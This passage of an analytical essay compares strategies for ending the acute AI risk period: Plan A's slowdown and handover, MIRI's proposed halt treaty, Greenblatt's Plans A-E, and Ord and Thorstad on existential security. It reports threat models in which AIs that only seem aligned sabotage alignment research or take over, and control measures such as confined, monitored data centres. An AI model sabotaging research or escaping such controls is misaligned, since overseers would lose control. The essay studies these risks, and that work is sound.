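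A pivotal process could involve coercion, as Yudkowsky says, but so could a pivotal act, and a process at least requires more than one government or company to agree to it. The dispute is about who should end the acute risk period and how. Critch agreed that humanity needs to change course substantially to become safer.

### Pressure inside the winning project

In MIRI's argument, time pressure ends with the acute risk period. Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024) that it could also arise among the people who have shut down the competing projects.

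In his scenario, the winners have almost everything they could want. A limited AI permanently removes the threat from all rival projects, keeps them calm and sane, and gives them unlimited time to decide on the design of a much more powerful AI. A majority can vote to launch that AI or to take away particular members' votes. The winners have been enhancing their own intelligence one group at a time, and the most recently enhanced group discovers that the enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they may take away its votes. The group therefore has a reason to press for an immediate launch, and since its members are the most capable, they may well persuade the rest.

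Cederborg acknowledges that every added detail makes the scenario less likely, but he also gives a version that requires only ordinary politics. In it, a launch needs a two-thirds majority in a referendum, and the supporters of one design are slowly losing ground to people with different values. If they have 72% of the vote and lose one percentage point a year, they have a little over five years to act. They may decide that a hasty launch is less risky than letting the other side choose.

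Haste is dangerous here because a design can have a serious flaw that nobody notices for years. Cederborg's example is a fairly prominent proposal for an AI that would act on humanity's combined wishes. The proposal turned out to give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. He adds that building an AI that does what its designers intend takes a different skill from seeing what is wrong with their intentions, so the winners may be good at the first and poor at the second.

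In the invented example above, the two-step route was attractive because an unhurried settlement had a 90% chance of going well. If pressure inside the project cut that to 50%, the two-step route would succeed only 40% of the time, no more often than the rushed settlement. Stopping every rival is therefore not enough to secure a stable period. The winners also need a way to keep their own members from making the permanent decision too early, and a simple voting rule may give those members a reason to hurry.

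### MIRI's change of course

MIRI itself lost confidence in the technical route. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its head, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024, says that alignment research is very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

Until shortly before then, MIRI had placed more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, because the obstacles to an agreement were obvious. It changed its mind because its hopes for alignment research had declined and because the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. This brought it closer to Critch's view that outsiders could be persuaded to help, although it described its policy efforts as very unlikely to succeed and every other plan it knew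 of as even less likely to.

MIRI now gave policy and communications priority over research. Its main policy aim was for the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI later drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.) If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build the legal and technical means to impose one later.

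Lisa Thiergart at MIRI disagreed with the new priorities and thought research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. Thiergart also thought the debate needed technical arguments aimed at government advisers, regulators and decision makers at AI companies more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

After the change, MIRI still had the bounded goal of ending the acute risk period, and said that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. But it recognised that regulators might find it hard to tell when they could safely let progress resume. Soares suggested that researchers work on enhancing human intelligence instead of building AGI, partly because the risks were much lower and partly because it would be much clearer whether they had succeeded. He and Yudkowsky hoped that the smarter humans could then solve alignment.

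## Buying time by a dated slowdown or an open-ended halt

MIRI wants a halt with no end date, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project recommended a slowdown with a target date in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two approaches are more similar than they look, because the slowdown can run past 2040 if needed and the halt can eventually end. Their deeper disagreement is about which AI systems people can safely build in the meantime.

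### How Plan A would use the decade

In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and each checks that the other complies. Development stops for about six months while they set up verification, then resumes under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. Companies still train and sell AI, but they have to publish how they do it so that governments and outside experts can look for dangerous practices.

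At full speed, companies would have built AI by 2030 that matches the top human experts in nearly every field. Under the ceiling, they reach that level in the mid-2030s, and the governments then stop them from going further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explained why the plan stops there in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks AI at this level is weak enough for people to control, but strong enough to do serious research and to double the economy every year. Until researchers have good reason to trust these systems, the plan relies on confining them to secure, closely watched data centres.

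The pause is meant to let expert-level AI help with alignment. Researchers would begin with ordinary science, such as cleaner training data and better tools for reading what an AI is thinking, until they had AIs that were honest in practice. Nobody could prove that these AIs would stay honest in every future situation, but a huge workforce of them could try to design systems that people can prove things about. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could finish this work within a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could do it in a few years.

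The plan ends in a handover, in which people give AI systems they judge trustworthy either the work of keeping later AI safe or wider authority. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, writes that around 2040 the AIs would get the final say over the most dangerous powers of government, while human leaders kept control of ordinary policy. For example, an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them.

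Alexander favors handing over this authority because he thinks the dangers of going slowly, such as cheating or a broken deal, come from people. Once trustworthy AIs can prevent those dangers, nobody has to hurry. Superintelligence arrives soon after the handover in the scenario, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story. If the AIs advised waiting until 2100, he thinks people should wait. The deal therefore has to last until the handover, after which the AIs can keep the world safe for as long as the remaining research takes.

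Handing authority to AIs relies heavily on the judgment that they are trustworthy, because people might be unable to take the authority back if that judgment proved wrong. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, remarks that the scenario seems to carefully avoid calling the handover wise, although its general tone suggests the handover will go well.

Alexander gives the expert-level AIs about ten years for their research, but a pause in the mid-2030s and a handover in 2040 leave only about five. The ten years cover the whole slowdown, including the years of cautious growth before the pause. Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, was even less precise in Axios' *First look* (2026), saying the process would take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

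### The reasons for not waiting longer

If extra time makes AI safer, advocates of a ten-year delay have to explain why it is better than a 50-year one. Alexander gives four reasons. He presents three as part of the plan and says the fourth, about dangers other than AI, does not appear in the main text.

The main worry behind the plan is that the deal will collapse. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the argument that treaties can't last forever, citing the START nuclear agreements, and that it is better to reach superintelligence sooner under good conditions than later in a chaotic race. Alexander concludes that the two countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

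Another concern is that a country could hide some of its AI chips and use them to train a dangerous AI in secret. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, and calculates that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If progress depended only on the number of chips, that 1.5% would need about 67 years to do what all of them could do in one. But a covert project could go much faster than that by stealing advances from the open projects.

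Kokotajlo takes this as a reason to continue development, because the open projects can adjust their speed to stay ahead of a covert one. If they stop, a large covert project will eventually overtake them. He would still have them go slowly, since faster progress gives a covert project more to steal.

Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a model that needs a city-sized data centre today may later need only university equipment. No government could then be sure that its rivals weren't hiding a few dangerous machines. Alexander thinks that cheap measures could slow this trend, but that stopping it might require authoritarian controls or a general slowdown in economic progress. He expects the problem to become pressing within a few decades.

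Alexander's own reason for limiting the delay is that AI could help prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters. As alignment research continues, the risk from AI falls while the accumulated risk from everything else rises, so at some point further delay does more harm than good. Formal models of optimal delay are attempts to measure this trade-off. Alexander thinks this reason allows a slightly longer wait than the others do, but still decades rather than centuries.

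These dangers change over time in different ways. The deal can collapse in any year, including the first. Hidden chips hardly matter at first but could matter a great deal after ten or 15 years, so a ten-year deal would avoid most of that danger, but a 30-year deal would not. Better technology mainly makes cheating easier and a deal harder to keep. The other disasters would count against a long halt even if everybody obeyed it. Someone who believes governments can make a durable treaty has an answer to the plan's chief worry but still has to address the other dangers.

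### A date that can slip

Kokotajlo says that governments can extend the pause if researchers have not solved alignment by 2040. In the scenario, governments hand over authority only because researchers have solved it by then. So 2040 is a guess about when researchers will succeed, and Plan A is closer to an open-ended halt than its title suggests.

The option to extend makes the plan safer, but it fits poorly with the argument for hurrying. If deals tend to collapse within a decade or two, governments cannot count on a second decade. Plan A then works only if the AI-assisted research finishes before the deal collapses. Kokotajlo thinks it probably would if governments carried out the plan very well. His overall view is much more pessimistic, partly because he and his co-authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%.

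The danger of a broken deal also depends on how close the world is to superintelligence at the time. The AI Futures Project estimates that full-speed development would take only about two months to get from AI that outperforms the top human experts to superintelligence. If Plan A's deal broke during its pause in the late 2030s, governments might have that long to react. If a halt at a much lower level of capability broke down, they would probably have longer. But researchers under Plan A would have learned more about safety before the collapse.

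Plan A also lets countries keep building data centres, so a new race could start with ten or even 100 times as much computing power. The AI Futures Project proposes making this growth reversible. Each country would put its new data centres where its rival could easily seize or destroy them, with China building in Canada and the US in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country would lose its new centres, and computing power would fall back to roughly its old level.

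According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen accepts that building more data centres is a good idea only if covert projects are a serious threat, inspections are reliable, and the threat to destroy the centres is reliable too. Tom Davidson, a researcher who criticised this part of the plan, would rather restrict the growth of computing power and let companies improve their algorithms. If a deal like that broke down, companies would need time to build more data centres. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's proposal a very reasonable alternative. He still prefers his own version because governments can destroy a data centre but cannot uninvent an algorithm.

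His team has run about 100 role-playing exercises of such situations. About ten began with the US and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In one that went badly, the players cut computing power sharply without opening up AI research to outsiders. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls this happening roughly twice. Role-playing is weak evidence about real governments, but the example shows how a slowdown can last several years without getting any closer to meeting the conditions for ending it.

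Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative he knows of is worse.

### How much time each level of cooperation buys

Plan A assumes that two rival governments cooperate closely for a decade. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked what people could do with less cooperation. He described five plans, A through E, ordered by how much political will they need.

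| Plan | Who makes time for safety | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading AI company that spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Little |
| E | Almost nobody | Hardly any |

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Kokotajlo estimates 15% for his own Plan A, but his figure is for total catastrophe, which may cover more than AI takeover.

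Plan A involves far more investment in safety and far more cooperation as well as more time, so the gap between 7% and 75% does not measure the value of each extra year. A ten-year delay without that investment and cooperation might achieve much less. Under Plan C, a company would use its few months to prepare a quick and possibly "janky" handover, while under Plan D a small team would try to make one plausibly safe. People with less time may therefore take the same step with less preparation.

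Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes sense if the long plans are unlikely to happen. By his estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by about 0.7 points. A campaign that made a ten-year deal one percentage point more likely could therefore do less good than helping a company use its last few months well.

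### The case for stopping first

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI reject the idea that people can safely develop AI up to expert level. Kokotajlo, who has discussed Plan A with people at MIRI, reports that they expect it to fail before the helpful AI workforce exists, because human decision makers would approve systems that only seemed aligned. They think the research meant to end the pause would then come from AIs with a reason to sabotage it.

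In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI researcher Aaron Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so it is sensible to brake now. By the same analogy, Plan A would have the driver continue slowly and park at a spot that the AI Futures Project believes is short of the edge. The case for the halt is strongest if nobody can tell where that spot is.

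MIRI's draft agreement would stop AI progress much earlier than Plan A. Scher and colleagues want to halt it before anyone creates AI that can automate AI research. They would ban new training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Companies had already passed that limit by 2025, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that year, took about four times as many operations to train. People could keep using existing AI systems that were safe.

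A limit on the size of training runs becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. The draft therefore also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence, and lets governments change the limit later. Scher considers the ban on research one of the weaker parts of the proposal, because compliance would be hard to check.

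The time a halt buys also depends on who joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China both stopped but did not make others do the same, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want the two countries to lead a worldwide coalition and enforce the halt even against countries that stay out. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also supports enforcement, because a few governments might be reckless enough to go ahead even if most understood the danger.

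Scher and colleagues also write that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Plan A may well be unacceptable by that standard, since Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at 15%. But a halt can also end in catastrophe if it collapses, so a fair comparison has to include that risk. The two sides disagree about both that risk and the risk of building expert-level AI.

The economy would keep developing during a halt. Kokotajlo guesses that if all AI progress had stopped in the summer of 2026, people would still have spent the next 20 years finding uses for the existing models, with effects comparable to those of the internet. He expects far more growth under Plan A, but these effects would make a halt easier to tolerate.

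### What would end a halt

Under a ten-year treaty, those who want more time have to win the argument again after a decade. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed treaty has no expiry date, so those who want to resume development have to make the case. This is an advantage if safety research takes longer than expected, but it doesn't protect against a government withdrawing.

The exit condition in MIRI's draft is that people can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They cite a late-2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" about safety and "strong public buy-in". These two conditions might not be met together, since the public might still object after scientists became confident, or lose patience before then.

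Scientific consensus is a hard condition to meet during a halt, because researchers could study existing models and improve the theory but could not test a safety method on the much more capable systems it was meant for. Some experts might remain unconvinced for that reason alone. Plan A has a milder version of this problem, since its expert-level AIs would give researchers better evidence but still would not be superintelligent.

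The enhanced human researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for might make it possible to end the halt, but it would have to continue until they had reached scientific confidence. They would also have to keep decent values, and Cederborg's scenario of enhancement gone wrong suggests they might not.

The main difficulty is how long this would take. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but it looks much harder than changing or selecting embryos. Suppose that embryo methods take 20 years to develop and that the first children need another 25 years to grow up and train as researchers. The halt would have to last 45 years before their work began. If it had an even chance of surviving each decade, it would have about a 4% chance of lasting that long. To give it an even chance of lasting all 45 years, governments would have to keep the yearly risk of collapse to about 1.5%.

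The scenario includes a halt called Plan S, for "shut it down". Kokotajlo is sympathetic to it. He concedes that it would avoid the enormous social upheaval of Plan A and might better prevent power from becoming concentrated in a few hands. In the versions he and his co-authors like best, governments stop companies from making frontier AI more capable, and development resumes once the world has had several years to plan a safe and widely beneficial way forward.

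Plan S can have a much shorter horizon than MIRI's draft because it ends once governments agree on a plan, which might take a few years, whereas MIRI wants researchers to have solved the main problems of alignment first. Plan A also begins with a brief halt of this kind. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a comparison of ways to regulate AI research, likens shutting down large-scale AI research to the six months in 2029 when the scenario's governments stop development. If they used those months to agree on Plan A, the sequence would closely resemble a short Plan S.

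### When each plan is preferable

The AI Futures Project says people should prefer Plan S if they think a deal would be stable and that building more capable AI early would do little for safety or would add more risk than it removed. It says they should prefer Plan A if they think a deal would be unstable and that building more capable AI early would be both helpful and safe. The group is uncertain, but it thinks a well-run Plan A would probably work, while even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

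An example with invented numbers shows how much the outcome depends on whether a deal lasts. Suppose Plan A turns out well 85% of the time if its deal holds for ten years, and a long halt turns out well 97% of the time if its deal holds for 40 years. If either deal breaks early, the race that follows turns out well 40% of the time.

| Yearly chance that the deal breaks | Plan A turns out well | Long halt turns out well |
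|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 84% | 93% |
| 0.8% | 82% | 81% |
| 2% | 77% | 65% |

The plans are about equally good when the yearly chance of collapse is just under 0.8%. The extra safety of the long halt is worth the wait only if the chance is lower than that. A halt of only a few years would look better than the one in the table if it brought the same gain in safety, but that is a large assumption.

The AI Futures Project's rule is less helpful in mixed cases. If the deal is unstable and expert-level AI is too dangerous to build, a halt will probably collapse, and Plan A will probably go wrong before the deal collapses. People who expect both problems have to choose the lesser risk or find a way to make the deal more stable. For example, governments could dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, so that a country that left the treaty would need years to restart. If the deal is stable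 and more capable AI is safe and useful, either plan could succeed, and the choice depends more on what people want from AI in the meantime.

Kokotajlo says he would move towards Plan S if he became convinced that governments could make deals that stayed stable for decades. He would want something faster if even a ten-year slowdown meant trusting China not to cheat. He expects supporters of a halt to call him too pessimistic about cooperation, and grants that they may be right. He also doubts that anyone, including policy experts in Washington, can predict what will be politically possible after a few more years of AI progress.

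### Who decides when to proceed

Both plans need somebody to decide whether the next step is safe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response to the scenario, argues that Plan A has no procedure for this. Plan A explains in detail how the US and China would watch each other's computing power and how each could destroy the other's data centres, but it has almost nothing on how they would settle a disagreement before either attacked.

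The critic points to an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. In general, countries end up banning whatever most of them consider unsafe, with more powerful countries counting for more. *Total research transparency would be nice*, which is much friendlier to the plan, also describes openness about research as the main way countries decide on the rules.

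The critic objects that international agreements are supposed to limit what countries can settle by force. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would resolve disputes, and there is little reason to expect the side with more bargaining power to be right about safety. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak, because radar can detect a missile launch, but experts could disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous.

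One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and had deliberately left the plan loose. He argued that openness and the threat of destroying data centres would already be a big improvement on the present situation, and said he would welcome a better proposal. That is a reasonable defence of Plan A against an unrestrained race, but it is less persuasive against a halt, because Plan A requires many more decisions about what is safe. Governments have to decide each time they raise the ceiling, and again before the handover. Kokotajlo himself thinks the plan is most likely to fail because regulators wrongly approve a dangerous AI, most probably in the early years, when they have the least experience.

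MIRI's draft agreement assigns decisions to an Executive Council that starts with the US and China and can admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes, so that the council can act quickly. The US and China could still deadlock over whether AI had become safe enough to resume development. Under a halt, a deadlock leaves the limits in place. Under Plan A, where each country regulates its own companies, it could leave one side free to go ahead and the other with little to threaten except destroying the data centres.

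## The view that success means existential security

A world that survives one dangerous period may still face another. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord therefore set the more demanding goal of existential security, which requires existential risk to be low and to stay low. Suppose that a treaty holds back AI development until 2040, when researchers learn to build superintelligence safely. That would meet the goal of surviving the acute risk period, but it would meet Ord's goal only if existential risk then stayed low, whether from later AI systems or from any other source.

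Ord thinks the present danger is unusually high. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that natural risks such as asteroids must be small because humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries. He puts them below about one in 1,000 per century. At one in 100, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. The risk rose when people built nuclear weapons and became able to destroy themselves, and Ord thinks it has risen further since. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He doubts that a period of such high risk can last, because within a few centuries people will either have reduced the risk or probably have suffered a catastrophe.

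### Preserving and protecting

Ord divides the work of reaching existential security into two tasks. The first is to preserve humanity's potential by getting out of immediate danger, and the second is to protect it by building lasting safeguards that make failure almost impossible in the long run. Confining a dangerous AI system is an example of preservation. Protection might require institutions that spot new risks early and governments patient enough to act on them. People can work on both tasks at once, and Ord doesn't think they have to foresee every future danger now.

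Existential security is the first of three stages in Ord's strategy for humanity. The second is the long reflection, in which people take as long as they need to work out what kind of future would be best, and the third is trying to bring that future about. MIRI's stable period has a similar purpose, but Ord wants lasting safeguards in place before the reflection begins.

Ord treats existential risk as a budget that all future generations share. He does not ask for zero risk, which he considers impossible to reach and possibly harmful to pursue. A constant risk of 1% per century would exceed the budget, since humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average, or 5% of the time it has already existed. If the risk began at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, because the risks would add up to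 a small finite total. A stable risk could also be acceptable if it were tiny. At one in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%.

Ord points out that a single effort can lower the risk in many later centuries, so lowering it century after century may take less work than it sounds. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of AI development, likewise assumes that a given amount of new safety knowledge halves the hazard at every later date. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and each century's research halves it. The chance of surviving every century is then about 65%, even if nobody works harder in later centuries than in this one. But new technologies could add danger as fast as research removes it. Ord suggests that the supply of dangerous new technologies may be limited, in which case this problem would eventually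 go away.

### Why surviving once may not be enough

A goal that covers only the acute risk period relies on whatever ends that period to deal with later dangers too. There are reasons to doubt that it would. A method that keeps one generation of AI under control may fail on a more capable one. Cheaper computing may put superintelligence within reach of more companies. AI may also speed up science enough to produce other weapons, such as new pathogens. If humanity has to get through five dangerous periods with a 10% risk each, the total risk is 41%. Keeping the total at 10% would require a risk of about 2% in each period.

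Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent. Inventing them took a few years, but the danger did not end once people had them. Ord describes an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, 17 years after the first atomic bombs. American ships were dropping practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain ordered his crew to fire it, and the political officer agreed. On any of the flotilla's other submarines, their agreement would have been enough, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board this one and talked the captain out of it.

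Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which could destroy the civilisation that draws them. Surviving one draw does not make the next one safer. The comparison may be too pessimistic for AI if, as McAleese argued, an aligned superintelligence could prevent later catastrophes.

### What surviving one century is worth

David Thorstad gave the best-known argument that escaping catastrophe once may be worth less than people think. People who believe existential risk is very high, around 20% this century, often also believe that reducing it is astronomically valuable, far more so than fighting poverty or disease. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that such a high risk makes the second belief harder to defend.

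His simplest model makes three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk, r. A catastrophe means extinction, after which there is no further value. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

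Now suppose somebody removes all of this century's risk but cannot affect later centuries. Humanity is then sure to get this century, worth v, and afterwards faces the same future as before. The gain is therefore v, whatever the level of risk.

| Risk per century | Value of the future | Value if this century is safe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 5v | v |
| 2% | 49v | 50v | v |
| 0.1% | 999v | 1,000v | v |

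Preventing a 20% risk this century is worth the same as preventing a 0.1% risk if every later century is as dangerous as this one. Preventing the larger risk is 200 times more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is 200 times shorter on average, so the two effects cancel.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model. In one, each century is better than the last, for instance because more people are alive. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, removing this century's risk is worth v/r, or five centuries at a risk of 20% and 500 at 0.2%. Faster growth raises both figures but widens the gap between them, so a high risk reduces the gain even more.

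Even if people could lower the risk in every future century at once, cutting it by 90%, from 20% to 2%, would add only 45 centuries. This is discouraging for containment, since few AI safeguards could plausibly lower all existential risk tenfold permanently.

### How far the risk has to fall

The result changes completely if this century is unusually dangerous. Thorstad calls the view that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the dangerous period the "time of perils hypothesis". The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined some civilisations learning to control their technology in time and others dying out.

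Suppose the risk is r this century and a much lower r_l in every later century. Removing this century's risk adds r to the chance of getting this century and the safer future after it. If one century is worth v, this century and that future are together worth v/r_l, so the gain is v × r/r_l. With a risk of 20% now and 0.1% later, the gain equals the value of 200 centuries. Under these assumptions, a higher present risk makes prevention more valuable, as most people would expect.

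The dangerous period also has to be short. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person has good reason to put great effort into staying alive, because a long life may follow, but surviving one more day hardly helps the second. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show how the value of removing a 20% risk this century depends on how many centuries the danger lasts and how low the risk is afterwards.

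| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no fall) | 1v | 1v | 1v | 1v | 1v |
| 1% | 20v | 16v | 9v | 4v | 1v |
| 0.1% | 200v | 160v | 83v | 28v | 4v |
| 0.01% | 2,000v | 1,600v | 820v | 269v | 30v |

The bottom row corresponds to Ord's estimate of natural risk, about one in 10,000 per century. Reaching it would require eliminating nearly all human-made risk. Even the more modest target of 0.1% per century allows a risk of only about one in 100,000 per year. An AI regime with a 0.5% chance of takeover each year would exceed that by a factor of 500.

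Thorstad's challenge therefore doesn't rule out Ord's position, but makes it depend on a forecast that the risk will soon fall very far. That forecast needs an explanation, because the danger comes from new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Without an explanation, the risk could just as easily rise.

### Wisdom

Ord's own explanation is that humanity's wisdom could catch up with its power. He compares humanity to an adolescent, strong enough to get into serious trouble but too impatient to think about the decades ahead. As it matures, it might acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. He thinks it would not be hard to manage new technology carefully if humanity could decide as one. In practice, if one country holds back, others may go ahead. He considered slowing technological progress extremely difficult and advised against spending effort arguing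 for it. He preferred to work on better institutions, including ones that help countries avoid such races.

Thorstad replies that Ord gives few reasons to expect enough improvement. Patience would require voters to support large sacrifices for people who will live thousands of years from now. Unity would make governments care about more people, but the government of a country with 5% of the world's population would care about only twenty times as many, and the risk has to fall by a factor of hundreds.

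The calculation about unity seems too pessimistic because it includes only how much more governments would care. A united world would also have no rival states racing to build dangerous technology, and for AI that may be the greater benefit. But Thorstad is right that nobody has shown how to achieve this unity within a century or two.

### Wealth

Economists have offered a more precise reason for the risk to fall, which is that richer societies buy more safety. Pollution sometimes follows this pattern, rising while a country industrialises, then falling once people are rich enough to care more about clean air than extra goods. Economists call this hump an environmental Kuznets curve.

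Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk could follow a similar curve. In a 2019 draft, he assumed that the hazard rises with consumption and falls with the output of "safety goods", which range from pollution controls to secure laboratories. If safety goods affect the hazard more strongly than consumption does, growth lowers the hazard even when society spends a constant share of its resources on safety. If consumption has a moderately stronger effect, the hazard rises at first and then falls as people move into safety work. If consumption has a much stronger effect and new ideas quickly become harder to find, catastrophe is unavoidable in the long run.

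Trammell and Aschenbrenner later built a simpler model in which technology itself is dangerous. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people allow themselves. People lower x by banning risky products or paying for safeguards. The exponents α and β determine how strongly each factor affects the hazard. The model assumes β is larger than α, so people can always lower the hazard by keeping consumption fixed and spending all further growth on safety.

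Whether people choose to do enough to stay safe depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1, doubling people's consumption halves the value of one more dollar to them. When γ is greater than 1, the value falls faster, and there is a limit to how much better off any amount of wealth can make them. As they get richer, staying alive becomes more attractive relative to further consumption. The hazard then eventually falls exponentially, and humanity has some chance of surviving forever.

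When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to prevent eventual catastrophe. When γ is less than 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Macroeconomists' central estimates of γ are around 1.5, which favours the hopeful case, where γ is greater than 1. The result holds even for people who care much more about the near future than about distant generations.

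In an illustrative simulation that starts in 1949, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2049. Humanity's chance of surviving for ever, counted from today, is about 65%. After the peak, the hazard falls very slowly. Technology eventually has to double five times for the hazard to halve, which takes about 170 years at the assumed growth rate of 2% a year. The dangerous period therefore lasts for centuries, and in that case Thorstad's formula gives much less value to avoiding catastrophe for a single century.

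Faster growth would shorten the acute risk period. If AI doubled technology's productive power every year, five doublings would take only five years. But the hazard would also peak much sooner, and governments would have to tighten their safety policies within months rather than decades.

Thorstad objected to the earlier version because it made consumption the source of danger, while the risks that worry people most, such as rogue AI, come from technology. The later model addresses that objection. Thorstad also objects that safety technology can itself be dangerous. The ability to deflect an asteroid could also allow somebody to steer one towards the Earth, and Ord himself thinks research on deflection would be a bad idea. For risks of this kind, spending more on safety may not lower the hazard.

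The assumption that policy is optimal is even harder to accept. The model has one planner who weighs the world's consumption against the world's safety. In reality, a country with 5% of the world's population pays for its own precautions but receives only about 5% of the benefit. Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, made a related objection in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's work. He argued that governments buy dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that they can have this fear at any level of wealth.

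AI companies and governments face similar pressure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technical factors. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result.

Some evidence suggests that richer societies spend more on safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a growing share of research and of spending in rich countries, and that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But people who pay for health care get most of the benefit themselves, and a government can enforce safety rules within its own borders. Preventing extinction requires countries to pay for one another's survival, and rising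 health budgets are weak evidence that they will.

### Settlement beyond Earth

Some people expect the danger to end when humanity spreads to other planets, because a disaster on one planet would then leave the others unharmed. Sagan argued that every surviving civilisation has to travel into space, and Elon Musk gives this as a reason for settling Mars.

Settling other planets would protect humanity very well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the whole natural risk for this century at only one in 10,000, so removing all of it would lower his estimate of total existential risk from about 16.67% to about 16.66%.

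Thorstad doubts that settling Mars would help much against misaligned AI. A system able to take control of the Earth could probably reach Mars too. The settlements would also share technology with the Earth, so their risks would not be independent of the Earth's. Some writers think settlement would add to the danger by creating new causes of war.

Settling distant star systems could eventually make humanity safer, because if nothing can travel faster than light, people living many light years away might have years to prepare for a threat. But Thorstad expects it to take many millennia to settle that many star systems, and the time of perils has to be much shorter than that. Ord believes humanity could one day spread across the galaxy, but he thinks surviving for long enough will be harder than reaching the nearest star, so settlement is likely to come after existential security and is a poor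 way to achieve it.

### Protective AI

Thorstad also mentions that an advanced AI might end the time of perils itself, for example by becoming a single authority able to manage every existential risk, but he sets this possibility aside as too large a subject for his paper. This possibility matters most for AI containment. It also avoids the main objections to the other proposals, because it could happen within decades and would not depend on rival governments continuing to cooperate.

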